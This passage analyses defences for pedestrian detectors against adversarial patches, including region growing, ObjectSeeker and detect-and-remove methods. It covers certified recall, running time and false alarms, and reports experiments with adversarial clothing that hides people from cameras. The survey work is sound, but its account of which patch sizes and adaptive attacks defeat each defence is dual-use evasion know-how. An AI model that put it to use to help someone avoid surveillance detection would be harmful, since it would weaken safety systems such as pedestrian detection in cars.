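Comparing boxes by IoU would cause the opposite problem. The box around an ordinary pedestrian grows as more of the body comes into view, so the IoU between the first box and the last may be too low for a match, and the program would classify the person as having disappeared. IoA avoids this because it divides the overlap by the area of the smaller box.

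### A patch on the torso

Suppose a person is 200 pixels tall in the image and wears a patch that runs from 50 to 110 pixels below the top of the head. The program starts with a region at the head and extends it downwards. The table gives invented confidence scores for this person with and without the patch. The detector's threshold is 0.3.

| Region, from the top of the head down | Contents | Score with the patch | Score without it |
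|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | Part of the head | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 50 pixels | Head and shoulders | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 80 pixels | The above and half of the patch | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 110 pixels | The above and the rest of the patch | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| 200 pixels | Whole body | 0.11 | 0.90 |

Without the patch, the detector finds the person at 50 pixels and in every larger region. With the patch, it finds the person at 50 and 80 pixels but loses them at 110, so the program raises an alarm without needing the patch's location as input. The 80- and 110-pixel regions also give a rough location for both the person and the patch.

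Suppose the patch is larger and covers everything except the shoes. A region with only the shoes might score 0.04, and every larger region includes some of the patch and scores no higher. The sequence is 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, the same as for an empty street, so there is no alarm. The patch hides the person in the whole image and leaves too little of the body visible for the detector to find the person in a part.

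An alarm therefore requires the detector to find the person in a region with little or none of the patch, and to miss them in a larger region. Enlarging the patch makes the first condition harder to meet. *We Can Always Catch You* relies on detectors being able to find a person from the face or the lower body alone. If that holds for the detector in use, the head would be enough to find someone whose patch runs from the neck to the ankles. The same patch would defeat the method if the detector needs to see the head and shoulders together.

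When a patch covers much more than half of the body, the method may work better than Gilroy and colleagues' results imply. Their detectors missed many people at that level of occlusion, but they processed the obstacle along with the visible part of the body. A region that stops at the edge of the patch leaves the obstacle out, which makes it closer to Docekal and colleagues' cropped photographs.

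Block size also matters. If each block is 40 pixels high and the patch leaves only the lowest 10 pixels of the body uncovered, a block that contains the shoes also contains pavement, part of the patch, or both. Distant people pose a similar problem even with an ordinary torso patch. The head of a pedestrian 50 pixels tall is only about 7 pixels high, so the first block that contains the head may also include part of the patch. Smaller blocks would help, but would add regions to check.

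### False alarms and running time

Region growing runs the detector many times on each image, so its running time depends mainly on how many regions the program tries. Onyenweaku and colleagues measured 77 milliseconds per frame for a small detector on a laptop processor. At that speed, 20 regions would take about 1.5 seconds.

Even at that speed, a camera running the method continuously would check about 56,000 images a day. If 1% of ordinary images raised an alarm, there would be about 560 false alarms a day, or 56 even at 0.1%. A test on many thousands of ordinary images would be needed to tell whether the method is practical for surveillance.

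At 1.5 seconds per frame, the program couldn't check every frame of a video, because a camera that records 25 frames per second would produce nearly 40 in that time. That may be acceptable for surveillance, where the program could still check six frames of someone who takes ten seconds to cross the scene. It is much less acceptable for a car, which travels about 21 metres in 1.5 seconds at 50 km/h.

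*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a benchmark of 11 defences, argues that accuracy in detecting patches is a poor basis for comparing them. It measures AP and the attack success rate instead, since a defence can detect most patches and still protect the detector badly. The share of patched images in which region growing raises an alarm is also a detection accuracy, and doesn't show how many of the hidden people get a correct box. An alarm may be enough for a guard, but a car needs the person's location. The region in which the detector last found the person could provide a rough box, and scoring those boxes would make the method easier to compare with others.

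The benchmark paper also criticises earlier studies for overlooking speed and patch size. Patch size matters especially for region growing, because a single detection rate combines results for patches that leave the head and legs visible with results for patches that leave very little visible. A more informative test would enlarge the patch in steps on the same people and report the detection rate at each size.

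### When ordinary images break the premise

Even without an attack, showing a detector more of a person can make detection worse. One of the networks in Henriksson and colleagues' test found a pedestrian only after a carton covered part of the body. In a similar case from image classification, a ladybird's label changed when Kelly and Chockler added a few pixels.

There are several ways this could happen as a region grows:

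- **Borderline scores.** If a person scores 0.32 in one region and 0.28 in the next, a threshold of 0.3 turns a tiny change into a disappearance.
- **Crowds.** When the region grows to include a friend standing in front, non-maximum suppression may delete the box around the person behind.
- **Image size.** Many detectors resize their input to a fixed size. If the program enlarges a small region to that size, a distant person may be large enough to detect there and too small in the whole image.
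- **Corrected mistakes.** A coat on a hook may look like a person in isolation. Once the hook and the wall come into view, the detector correctly drops the detection, and the program treats the correction as an attack.

A person carrying a large object would probably also cause false alarms. In some of Henriksson and colleagues' frames, the full-body network stopped detecting a person when a carton covered the upper body. If the legs alone were enough to detect the person in any of those frames, region growing would start at the legs, detect the person, and raise a false alarm when it reached the carton.

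Whether that counts as an error depends on the system's purpose. In a car, an alarm is useful if it reveals a pedestrian the detector would have missed, whatever caused the miss. But a system meant to identify people evading a camera would wrongly flag someone who was only carrying a box. To measure how often ordinary obstruction triggers an alarm, researchers could replace each patch with a neutral cover, such as a plain board of the same size in the same place. If alarms were nearly as common with the board as with the patch, the method would mostly be detecting obstruction.

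The risk also grows with the number of comparisons. Suppose an ordinary image has a 0.1% chance of breaking the premise at each step, and the program makes 50 independent comparisons per image. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. In practice, neighbouring regions share most of their pixels, so the comparisons aren't independent and the true figure would differ. But a finer search for small free parts of the body will generally mean more false alarms as well as a longer running time.

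To fix this, the program could require a larger drop, raising an alarm only if the score is at least 0.5 in the smaller region and below 0.3 in the larger one. The borderline case would no longer count, but the torso patch would still trigger an alarm because the score falls from 0.62 to 0.08. However, the program would ignore a patched person whose free parts never score above 0.4, even though the detector can find that person in a small region.

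### The signature-based method, and attackers who know about it

The same 2021 paper describes a faster defence that does depend on a signature shared by existing patches. The researchers found this signature using visual explanations of the detector's output. The program filters out image content with those features, much as antivirus software looks for known pieces of malicious code.

The researchers also designed a new way of generating patches that could evade the filter. An attacker who knows which features the filter detects may therefore be able to make patches without them.

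The premise of region growing doesn't refer to those features, so removing them gives the attacker no direct advantage against it.

However, a patch built to avoid the filter does not fully test region growing. A proper adaptive attack would use knowledge of how the program chooses and compares regions. The method's main strength is that even this attacker can't control the pixels outside the patch. If the head is visible and is enough for a detection, the detector will succeed on any region that contains the head and excludes the patch. The attacker can still exploit the method's other requirements, such as a large enough uncovered part of the body and a region that happens to isolate it.

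Running the two methods together would combine their strengths, but it would save little time. Suppose the program runs the filter first and uses region growing only on images that pass. If the filter takes a time *a* per image, region growing takes a time *b*, and the filter flags a share *f* of images, the average time per image is

*a* + *b* × (1 − *f*)

Nearly all images from a real camera contain no patch, so *f* is close to 0 and the average is almost *a* + *b*, the same as running both methods on every image. It would be more practical to run the filter on as many frames as possible and region growing only occasionally.

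Feng, Li and colleagues, from the same research group, later took a different approach in *Fight Fire with Fire*. They add their own patterns to the image before the detector processes it. One kind, called a canary, probes for an adversarial patch, and another, called a woodpecker, counteracts it. The program then checks the detector's output for signs of an attack, so the method, like region growing, requires no change to the detector.

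Feng and colleagues also vary the patterns at random, which makes it harder for an attacker to prepare for a particular arrangement. Region growing could likewise choose its seeds and directions at random. That would make the search less predictable, but it wouldn't help with the patch that leaves only the shoes in view, because no region contains enough of the person.

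## Searching for the person in one part of the image at a time: ObjectSeeker

Region growing raises an alarm when it reveals a hidden person, but it has not been proven to work against every patch. ObjectSeeker, which Xiang and colleagues posted in 2022, also runs a detector on parts of an image, but it returns a box instead of an alarm. For some objects, it also provides a proof that patches within stated limits on number, size and position cannot hide them, even if the attacker chooses every pixel in the patches and knows every detail of the defence. Certified recall is the share of labelled objects for which this proof holds.

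### DetectorGuard, the earlier certified defence

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) gave the first such proof for hiding attacks. On each image, the system runs an ordinary detector that draws boxes and a second model that maps how likely each location is to contain an object. If the map shows an object where the detector has drawn no box, the system raises an alarm. For a certified object, the system is guaranteed to either detect part of it or raise an alarm.

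The second model is adapted from image classifiers that resist patches. As in a BagNet, each of its features depends on only a small square of the image, so a small patch can corrupt only some of them. If the patch is *p* pixels wide, each square is *r* pixels wide and the squares start *s* pixels apart, the number of corrupted features in each direction is at most

(*p* + *r* − 1) / *s*, rounded up

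If each feature is computed from a 33-pixel square and the squares start 8 pixels apart, a 32-pixel patch can affect 8 features in each direction. The model limits the influence of any small group of features, so the patch can't easily change the result.

This method is limited by the accuracy of patch-resistant classifiers. Xiang and Mittal note that the best one at the time lost more than 20 points of accuracy on ImageNet. They tuned the map so that most of its errors were missed objects, because the system can then fall back on the ordinary detector's boxes. This keeps performance on ordinary images high, but the guarantee doesn't cover objects missing from the map. ObjectSeeker has no second model and relies on an ordinary detector's ability to find objects from a partial view.

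### Blanking half of the image

ObjectSeeker lays *k* evenly spaced horizontal lines and *k* vertical lines over the image. For each horizontal line, it runs the detector twice, once with everything above the line blanked and once with everything below it blanked. It does the same with the left and right sides of each vertical line. This gives 4*k* masked images, or 120 at the default setting of *k* = 30. The detector also runs once on the unmasked image, for 121 runs in total.

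The program doesn't need to know the patch's location, size or shape. If a line misses the patch, the whole patch lies on one side of it, so one of the two masks for that line removes the patch completely. The detector then processes a clean view, which contains no pixels that the attacker controls.

The person in the region-growing example is 200 pixels tall and wears a patch that runs from 50 to 110 pixels below the top of the head. Suppose the label is 80 pixels wide, the patch is 60 pixels wide and centred, and the image measures 640 by 480 pixels. At *k* = 30, the horizontal lines are 16 pixels apart and the vertical lines 21. The table gives the most of this person that a clean view can show, depending on where the lines fall.

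| Side of the patch left in view | What remains of the person | Size, out of 80 by 200 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Above | Head, perhaps with the shoulders | 80 wide, 34 to 50 high |
| Below | Hips and legs | 80 wide, 74 to 90 high |
| Left or right | A strip down one side | 0 to 10 wide, 200 high |

The patch covers only 23% of the label, but no clean view shows more than 45% of it. Each mask removes an entire half of the image, so the head and legs appear together only in a strip too narrow to be much use. ObjectSeeker can guarantee detection of this person only if the detector finds someone from the head, the legs or that strip.

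As in region growing, a clean view leaves out the obstacle. But a half-blank image is unlike an ordinary photograph, and Xiang and colleagues used detectors that were not specially trained on such images.

### Turning 121 sets of boxes into one

Running the detector so many times produces many boxes around the same object. Reporting them all would preserve the guarantee but make precision very low, so ObjectSeeker removes duplicates in two steps.

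ObjectSeeker first compares the boxes from masked images (masked boxes) with those from the unmasked image (base boxes). It deletes a masked box if more than 60% of that box's area lies inside a base box of the same class. The share of the masked box that lies inside the base box is called IoA, and the 60% limit is the filtering threshold, τ.

The program then groups the remaining masked boxes, putting two in the same group if at least 90% of one lies inside the other. It merges each group into a single box and outputs the merged boxes along with all the base boxes.

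On an ordinary image, the base box around a pedestrian deletes nearly all the masked boxes, and the output is the same as without the defence. When a torso patch hides the pedestrian, there is no base box, so the masked boxes remain. Several views may return boxes around the head and shoulders, each slightly taller than the last, and these merge into one box. Boxes around the legs merge into another. Because the two merged boxes don't overlap, the program may report two people where there is one.

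False detections in a masked image can also reach the output. To limit this, Xiang and colleagues require more confidence for masked boxes than for base boxes. If the threshold for base boxes is *b*, the threshold for masked boxes is

the larger of α and *b* + (1 − *b*) × β

where α and β are settings between 0 and 1 that depend on the detector and the dataset. For one of their detectors both are 0.8, so a base threshold of 0.3 gives a masked threshold of 0.86. A detector that finds a pair of legs with a confidence of 0.7 would count as successful in most tests of partial views, but ObjectSeeker would ignore that box.

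### Why the guarantee holds

To certify an object, an evaluator considers every position the patch could take. For each one, the evaluator looks for a clean view with a box of the right class that meets this condition:

(|b_m| × τ − |b_m outside b_gt|) / |b_gt| > T

Here b_m is the masked box, b_gt is the labelled box, and the vertical bars stand for area. T is the share of the label that the final output must cover. The object is certified if and only if a suitable box exists for every position.

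In a clean view, the mask hides the whole patch, so the view is identical to one made from the unpatched photograph. The detector therefore returns the same boxes for that view whatever the attacker prints. The evaluator can find those boxes by running the detector on masked copies of ordinary photographs, without creating any patches.

The attacker can still interfere later, because the patch is visible in the unmasked image and in many of the masked ones. The patch might produce a false base box that causes the good masked box to be deleted, so the proof has to cover two cases.

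If no base box deletes the masked box, the masked box goes on to the merging step. Merging can only make a box larger, so the merged box covers at least as much of the label as the masked box did.

If a base box does delete b_m, it must cover more than τ of b_m's area. In the worst case, the covered area includes all of b_m that lies outside the label. That still leaves more than |b_m| × τ − |b_m outside b_gt| inside the label, which is the top line of the condition. The base box is part of the output, so the output covers more than T of the label in this case too.

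For the 80 by 200 label, with an area of 16,000 pixels and τ = 0.6, the condition gives these values:

| Masked box | Area | Area outside the label | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half, 80 by 100 | 8,000 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Lower half, too wide, 100 by 100 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.25 |
| Face, 25 by 30 | 750 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Whole label, 80 by 200 | 16,000 | 0 | 0.60 |

The face box is enough at T = 0, the setting Xiang and colleagues use for their main results. At that setting, a masked box qualifies if more than 40% of it lies inside the label. Even a perfect box around the whole object reaches 0.6, so no object can be certified for a T of 0.6 or more. Raising τ would raise this limit, but the program would delete fewer duplicates.

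The guarantee doesn't limit the size of the output box, so an attacker might satisfy the rule by producing a base box that covers the whole image, which wouldn't give a useful location. It also doesn't stop the attacker from adding false boxes elsewhere. Xiang and colleagues also built a version that certifies an IoU above 0.5, but only for patches far from the object. With YOLOR, a one-stage detector, this version certified 48.3% of objects on PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs with 20 classes.

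### How many objects ObjectSeeker can certify

Xiang and colleagues tested a square patch covering 1% of the image, about 55 by 55 pixels in a 640 by 480 photograph. They grouped its positions into three types. A "far" patch is more than a tenth of the image away from the object, an "over" patch overlaps the object's labelled box, and a "close" patch is anywhere in between.

ObjectSeeker uses YOLOR and a version of Mask R-CNN with a Swin Transformer backbone. Each detector's confidence threshold was set so that it found 80% of objects in ordinary VOC and KITTI images, or 60% in COCO images. The table gives certified recall at T = 0, along with AP at an IoU of 0.5 on images without a patch, both as percentages.

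| Dataset and detector | Far | Close | Over | AP without the defence | AP with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, YOLOR | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 | 94.3 | 92.9 |
| VOC, Swin | 68.0 | 55.2 | 22.5 | 93.9 | 92.6 |
| COCO, YOLOR | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 | 70.3 | 69.3 |
| COCO, Swin | 34.9 | 24.8 | 11.7 | 69.6 | 68.9 |
| KITTI, YOLOR | 82.3 | 48.9 | 10.3 | 93.2 | 92.9 |

So for 18.0% of the objects in VOC, no single patch of this size and shape can hide the object from the YOLOR version, wherever the attacker puts the patch. Certified recall was the same for patches at any position as for "over" patches, so patches on the object are the hardest case.

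These figures cover all classes, and certified recall for people alone may differ. KITTI, whose labels are merged into cars, pedestrians and cyclists, is the closest to street use and has the lowest certified recall for patches on the object. The 82.3% for far patches exceeds the 80% of objects found in ordinary images because at T = 0 any overlap with the label counts, while the ordinary count requires an IoU above 0.5.

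ObjectSeeker lowers AP on ordinary images by only about 1 point. Some of this drop comes from confusion between similar classes. With half of the image blank, a detector may label part of a motorbike as a bicycle, and a base box labelled "motorbike" doesn't delete a masked box labelled "bicycle".

DetectorGuard can't certify class labels, so the fairest comparison uses a version of ObjectSeeker that ignores them. On VOC with YOLOR, that version certified 61.9% of objects against far patches, compared with 32.7% for DetectorGuard. The figures were 49.8% and 25.1% for close patches, and 21.5% and 12.0% for patches on the object. DetectorGuard also raised false alarms on 5.2% of ordinary images, whereas ObjectSeeker raises no alarms. The gap in certified objects was wider on COCO, where ObjectSeeker certified 18.1% for patches on the object and DetectorGuard certified 3.0%.

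### Larger patches and stricter requirements

When Xiang and colleagues enlarged the patch from 1% to 10% of the image, certified recall hardly changed for far and close patches. A line still fits between the patch and the object, so a mask can cover the patch and leave the object in view. For patches on the object, certified recall fell steadily because a larger patch leaves smaller patch-free views.

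The patch's shape mattered less. Rectangles covering 1% of the image were tested in shapes from 16 times as wide as high to 16 times as high as wide, and the results for patches on the object ranged from 16.8% to 21.3%. A certificate for a rectangle also holds for any smaller shape that fits inside it, such as a circle.

Raising T has a much greater effect. Suppose the 60-pixel patch from the earlier example moves to the middle of the body. A clean view can then show at most an area of 80 by 70 pixels, either above or below the patch. A perfect box around that area gives a value of 0.6 × 5,600 / 16,000, or 0.21, so even an ideal detector couldn't certify this person at T = 0.3.

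The averages over all values of T follow this pattern, at 34.5% for far patches, 25.7% for close patches and 4.35% for patches on the object. If certified recall stayed constant up to the ceiling of 0.6, the averages would be about 35%, 28% and 11%. Objects with a far patch therefore keep almost all their certificates as T rises, while the average for patches on the object is less than half of what it could be.

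The right value of T depends on the use. Any overlap may be enough for counting people. Xiang and colleagues suggest a higher T for a robot that steers around large obstacles, because it must account for how far each one extends.

### Why 18% understates how well the detector finds partial views

Certified recall measures the worst case for each object, so the 18% figure does not mean that YOLOR finds only 18% of objects from a partial view. If the detector finds an object in a clean view for 99 of 100 patch positions but misses it for the last, the object counts as uncertified, just like one that the detector never finds.

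This can make a large difference. Suppose that the patch has 30 distinct positions on each object and the detector succeeds at each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it succeeds at all 30 is

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

so certified recall would be 21% for a detector with a 95% success rate. Real positions aren't independent, because neighbouring ones leave nearly the same view, so the effect would be smaller. It could still account for much of the gap between certified recall and the detection rates in the tests with pasted cartons and walls.

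Small objects also lower certified recall, because the patch may cover them completely. In VOC, 9.7% of objects are smaller than the patch, compared with 47.2% in COCO. If none of these could be certified, YOLOR's certified recall among the larger objects would be about 20% on VOC and 29% on COCO. Small objects therefore explain much of the low certified recall on COCO but little of it on VOC. Among VOC's larger objects, certified recall also rose with object size, presumably because more of the object remains visible in each clean view.

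ObjectSeeker's masking also makes the test harder, because it blanks half of the image to remove a patch that covers 1% of it. In the torso example, the patch leaves 77% of the label uncovered, but the detector never processes all of that area at once. A mask that fitted the patch exactly would leave the head, arms and legs in view together. More lines would bring the masks closer to the edge of the patch, but each mask would still remove a whole side of the image, and certified recall hardly improved beyond *k* = 30.

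The results for far patches suggest that the high confidence threshold also matters. When the patch is far from the object, a clean view can contain the entire object, so partial views can't explain why YOLOR's certified recall on VOC was only 58.9% when it found 80% of objects in ordinary images. Most likely, many boxes fell below the stricter threshold for masked images. Lowering the threshold raised certified recall but also produced more false boxes.

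So even complete views lead to a certificate for only 59% of objects, and the 18% should be compared with that figure, not with 100%. The lenient rule at T = 0, on the other hand, raises certified recall, because it accepts a box around a tiny part of the object. For both reasons, certified recall is a poor estimate of how well the detector finds objects from partial views, although it is a sound lower limit on what the defence protects.

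An object without a certificate isn't necessarily vulnerable. An attacker would still have to find a pattern that defeats every relevant view and print it so that it works on camera. The proof assumes that the attacker can set each pixel of the patch to any value, which is harder to do with ink and in changing light.

### Several patches at once

The guarantee covers only one patch. If someone wears one patch on the chest and another on the shins, masking everything above the waist leaves the one on the shins in view, while masking everything below the neck removes both but leaves only the head visible.

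Masks can be combined to remove two patches. For example, blanking everything above the waist and everything below the knees would leave only a band across the thighs. Xiang and colleagues tested this with YOLOR on 200 VOC photographs, using pairs of patches that each covered 0.5% of the image. They applied every combination of two masks from the 40 for *k* = 10.

The certified recall was 51.7% for far patches, 24.6% for close ones and 5.1% for patches on the object. These figures are less certain than those for a single patch. There are over 100 billion ways to place two patches in a photograph of 600 by 1,000 pixels, so the researchers checked only one in 2,500. An unchecked pair might void some certificates, so the true figures could be lower.

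The running time also grows quickly with the number of patches. With 120 masks there are up to 7,260 different combinations of two, so at the laptop speed of 77 milliseconds per run, a single image could take about nine minutes. Each further patch multiplies the number of combinations again, so the approach isn't practical for a crowd in which everyone wears a patch.

An attack can also be too large for the proof to cover. In *Adversarial Background*, Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues covered the whole scene behind people with an adversarial texture. In simulation, person recall fell by 43 percentage points for an undefended YOLOv5s and by 35 points with ObjectSeeker running. This doesn't contradict the proof, because a texture across the whole scene leaves no clean view.

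### Running time

At *k* = 30, the 121 runs would take about 9 seconds per image on the same laptop, but they are independent, so several processors can share them. Xiang and colleagues measured 771 milliseconds per image on one graphics card with *k* = 10 and images 1,280 pixels wide, and 117 milliseconds on eight cards. Reducing the width to 640 pixels brought this down to 40 milliseconds, or 25 images per second.

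The faster setting lowered certified recall on VOC only slightly, from 58.8% to 58.4%. These figures are apparently for far patches, where the object can remain whole and the exact position of the lines matters less. At 320 pixels, certified recall fell to 41.2%.

Eight graphics cards for one camera may be acceptable in a research laboratory, but that is a lot to put in a car. ObjectSeeker certified more objects than DetectorGuard only when it could use more than about 20 times the running time of an ordinary detector. With less computing power, DetectorGuard is the better choice, since it takes only about twice as long as an ordinary detector. Xiang and colleagues suggest using ObjectSeeker on recorded video, or on only some of the frames in a live system.

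### How it compares with defences that offer no guarantee

Two comparisons from 2025 tested ObjectSeeker against actual patches, and their results conflict. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, the benchmark of 11 defences, used the default settings of *k* = 30 and τ = 0.6. With one patch, ObjectSeeker raised person AP from 32.2 to 69.2 for YOLOv3 and from 43.7 to 71.5 for Faster R-CNN. With two patches, the scores were less than half a point lower. DetectorGuard scored within a point of ObjectSeeker, while PAD and NutNet, which try to locate and remove the patch, stayed above 80.

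In *DISPATCH*, Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025) found that ObjectSeeker made detection worse. Their own defence, DisPatch, uses an image generator to redraw the whole picture, then replaces the areas that changed most with the redrawn version. They put a patch on every person in the 288 test photographs of INRIA-Person and tried three kinds of attack. They tested ObjectSeeker with only two of their three detectors, so their overall averages (49.7 for ObjectSeeker, 68.6 with no defence and 89.3 for DisPatch) don't cover the same cases. The table averages only Faster R-CNN and DETR, the two detectors tested with every method.

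| Defence | mAP at an IoU of 0.5, no patches | mAP at an IoU of 0.5, patch on every person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4 | 70.4 |
| ObjectSeeker | 90.1 | 49.7 |
| DisPatch | 96.0 | 90.4 |

Ma and colleagues attribute the poor result to ObjectSeeker's assumption of a single patch. That explains why the guarantee doesn't apply, but not why detection was worse with the defence than without it. ObjectSeeker's output includes every base box, so adding it to a detector should produce extra boxes without removing correct ones. Yet adding it to Faster R-CNN reduced average recall from 54.6% to 15.2% under one of the attacks, and from 72.2% to 65.0% on images without patches.

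A higher confidence threshold for the base boxes could have caused this. A patch that hides only part of someone may still lower the confidence of their box, and if the threshold then removes that box, both recall and mAP fall. Xiang and colleagues say that the thresholds need adjusting for each detector and dataset, so the comparison is weak evidence about how well ObjectSeeker can handle several patches when its thresholds suit the detector.

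Scoring by mAP also puts ObjectSeeker at a disadvantage in both studies. When a torso patch hides someone, ObjectSeeker may return separate boxes around the head and the legs. Either box would satisfy the guarantee at T = 0, but both may be too short to count as correct detections under mAP.

The higher scores of the other defences apply only to the patches in the tests. In the benchmark, adaptive attacks could substantially bypass many existing defences, although PAD was largely unaffected. No adaptive attack within the limit can succeed on an object with an ObjectSeeker certificate, but fewer than one in four objects in VOC have a certificate when the patch may be anywhere.

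### Certified defences since ObjectSeeker

ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard were still the only two certified defences in the 2025 benchmark. Newer work on certified protection against patches has mostly dealt with image classifiers. *LipSSD* (2026) notes that detection is harder partly because a detector's output isn't a single class label. One of the certified detection methods it reviews protects both boxes and classes, but against small changes spread across the image rather than against a patch.

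Many of the classifier defences build on PatchCleanser, which also blanks parts of the image. It uses small masks, chosen so that at least one covers the patch wherever it is. PatchCleanser certifies an image if the classifier gives the right label under every pair of masks. This is stricter than ObjectSeeker's requirement of only one good patch-free view for each patch position. A classifier has to choose one label when the views disagree, whereas a detector can report all the boxes it finds and accept some false ones.

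*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a more efficient set of masks and raises certified accuracy by up to 13.4 percentage points over PatchCleanser. Existing masking methods can certify an ordinary photograph but not one that already contains an adversarial patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) can certify some patched photographs too, with a certified accuracy of 35.1% on ImageNet for patches 16 pixels wide.

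*PatchDEMUX* (2025) comes closer to detection because it protects classifiers that list everything in an image, such as "person, dog, car". It reports both certified precision and certified recall. It draws no boxes, so it could guarantee that a street scene contains a person but couldn't locate them.

The most useful idea for ObjectSeeker may be to train its detector on masked images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) trains a classifier entirely on such images, and PatchCleanser's proof still applies because only the training changes. ObjectSeeker's proof doesn't depend on how the detector was trained either. Training on images with one half blank might therefore raise the detector's confidence when only a head or a pair of legs is visible, and so raise certified recall without changing the guarantee.

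## When the patch covers much of the body

A larger adversarial patch gives the attacker more pixels that can lower the detector's "person" score. It also covers more of the body, so a defence that removes the patch leaves the detector with less of the person to detect them from.

The balance between the two effects shifts as the patch grows. When a patch grows from 12% of the person's box to 26%, the attacker controls more than twice as many pixels, while the uncovered share falls only from 88% to 74%. When it grows from 50% to 90%, the attacker controls fewer than twice as many pixels, but the uncovered share falls from 50% to 10%. An oversized patch covers a larger share of the object than a defence was designed or tested for.

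### Locating the patch and removing it

Many defences try to find the patch and remove it before the detector runs, a strategy that Ma and colleagues call "detect and remove". They differ mainly in how they find the patch, and *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* describes several. LGS locates it by abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and Jedi by high entropy, meaning pixel values that are irregular and hard to predict. SAC uses a model trained to outline patches, then removes the outlined area. NutNet uses a network trained to reconstruct only ordinary images and flags any region it reconstructs badly.

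The program then fills the region with black or grey, or repaints it from its surroundings. If it removes the whole pattern, the result is an ordinary case of partial occlusion. Repainting can't bring back the covered part of the body, because it isn't in the image. A generator can paint a plausible torso, but only as an estimate based on the parts of the body that are still visible.

The defence therefore works only if the mask covers enough of the pattern and the detector can find the person from the unmasked part of the body. The consistency alarm and ObjectSeeker don't have to locate the patch, but they also need enough of the body to be uncovered for a detection.

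### Enlarging the patch by half

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how patch size affects a defence called feature-norm clipping. Patches tend to produce unusually strong responses in a detector's feature maps, so this defence caps the response strength at every location. It doesn't blank anything out or make any assumption about the size of the patch.

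The researchers put square patches on people in the INRIA-Person photographs and ran Faster R-CNN. The edge of the standard patch was 0.2 times the diagonal of the person's box, and they enlarged it in steps to 1.5 times that length. If the edge is *c* times the diagonal of a box of width *w* and height *h*, the patch has this share of the box's area:

share = *c*² × (*w*² + *h*²) / (*w* × *h*)

For a box of 80 by 200 pixels, the standard patch is 43 pixels wide and covers about 12% of the box. The largest patch is 65 pixels wide and covers about 26%. Both patches cover a larger share of the body, because the box also contains some background.

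At the standard patch size, the defended detector kept an AP above 53% against every kind of patch tested, compared with 37.3% for the undefended detector. Against an adaptive attack, AP fell quickly as the patch grew. At 1.5 times the standard size, the defence gave no significant benefit.

At this size, the patch's pattern is a bigger problem than the torso it hides. The loss of visible body can't explain this result, because patches of the same size made without knowledge of the defence left AP above 60%. The detector could still find many of these people from what remained visible. A centred patch of 65 pixels leaves 68 pixels of the example box free above it and 68 below, enough for the head and shoulders and most of the legs. Even if a defence removed the patch perfectly, about 26% of the person would be hidden, which is within Caltech's "partial" band.

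The experiment tests only one defence and one detector. Its largest patch is also much smaller than one that would leave very little of the body uncovered.

### Clothing that leaves little but the head

Carrying a board larger than one's own body would usually draw attention, so Zhang and colleagues next tested patterned shirts and trousers. They first rendered a three-dimensional figure in these clothes against photographs of real scenes. The undefended Faster R-CNN had an AP of 88.5% when the clothes had a random texture and 0.03% when they had an optimised one.

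None of the nine defences tested raised AP above 6% when the texture was optimised against the defence. Seven failed even against a texture made for the undefended detector. Adversarial training, which trains a detector on images altered to mislead it, did much better against that texture, with an AP of 62.7%, but its AP fell to 6.0% once the texture was optimised against it.

For a physical test, the researchers had the clothes made and filmed two people turning around in them. The table shows the percentage of video frames in which the person went undetected. One set of clothes was designed to fool the undefended detector, and another was designed with knowledge of two of the nine defences, adversarial training and feature-norm clipping.

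| Defence | What it does | Clothes made for the undefended detector | Clothes made with knowledge of two defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Adversarial training | Trains on misleading images | 5.5 | 64.8 |
| IDBD | Suppresses irregular regions | 25.0 | 69.5 |
| UDF | Adds a protective frame around the image | 72.7 | 81.3 |
| LGS | Suppresses abrupt pixel changes | 28.1 | 82.8 |
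| Jedi | Repaints high-entropy regions | 78.9 | 87.5 |
| APE | Clips unusual features in suspect regions | 92.2 | 94.5 |
| SAC | Outlines and removes patches | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| NAPGuard | Boxes and removes patches | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Feature-norm clipping | Caps feature strength | 95.3 | 98.4 |

With SAC or NAPGuard, the detector had exactly the same rates as it did undefended, both for these clothes and for two other sets. The defences probably didn't recognise the clothes as a patch, so they left the images unchanged. Both rely on models trained to recognise patches, and a whole outfit may look too different from the training examples.

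The person's head was uncovered, yet most of the defended detectors missed the person in most frames. Every defence failed in more than 80% of frames taken from directly in front. Side views were generally easier, probably because the camera saw less of the pattern.

However, the scoring may exaggerate the failure. A frame counted as a miss unless a "person" box had a confidence above 0.5 and an IoU above 0.5 with a hand-drawn box around the person, so a box around only the face would count as a miss. The AP scores for the rendered figures also required an IoU of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the detector drew a shorter box. Their results show that the head rarely led to an adequate box around the whole person, but the detector may still have responded to it.

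### Why a visible face may not be enough

A plain obstacle only hides evidence that a person is there, but an optimised pattern also lowers the score that the remaining evidence would have produced. The simplified points-based detector from the earlier example shows the difference if the torso also counts towards the score and the threshold for reporting a person stays at 1.5 points.

| What the detector receives | Head | Torso | Legs | Total |
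|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole body | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Plain board over the torso | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Adversarial patch on the torso | 2 | −3 | 2 | 1 |
| The same patch, blanked out | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Adversarial clothes on torso and legs | 2 | −3 | −3 | −4 |
| The same clothes, blanked out | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The head alone gives 2 points, which is enough for a detection unless the patch or the clothes subtract points. Blanking the pattern restores the detection in both cases. If the detector needed 3 points, blanking would still work for the torso patch but not for the clothes, because too little of the person would be left visible.

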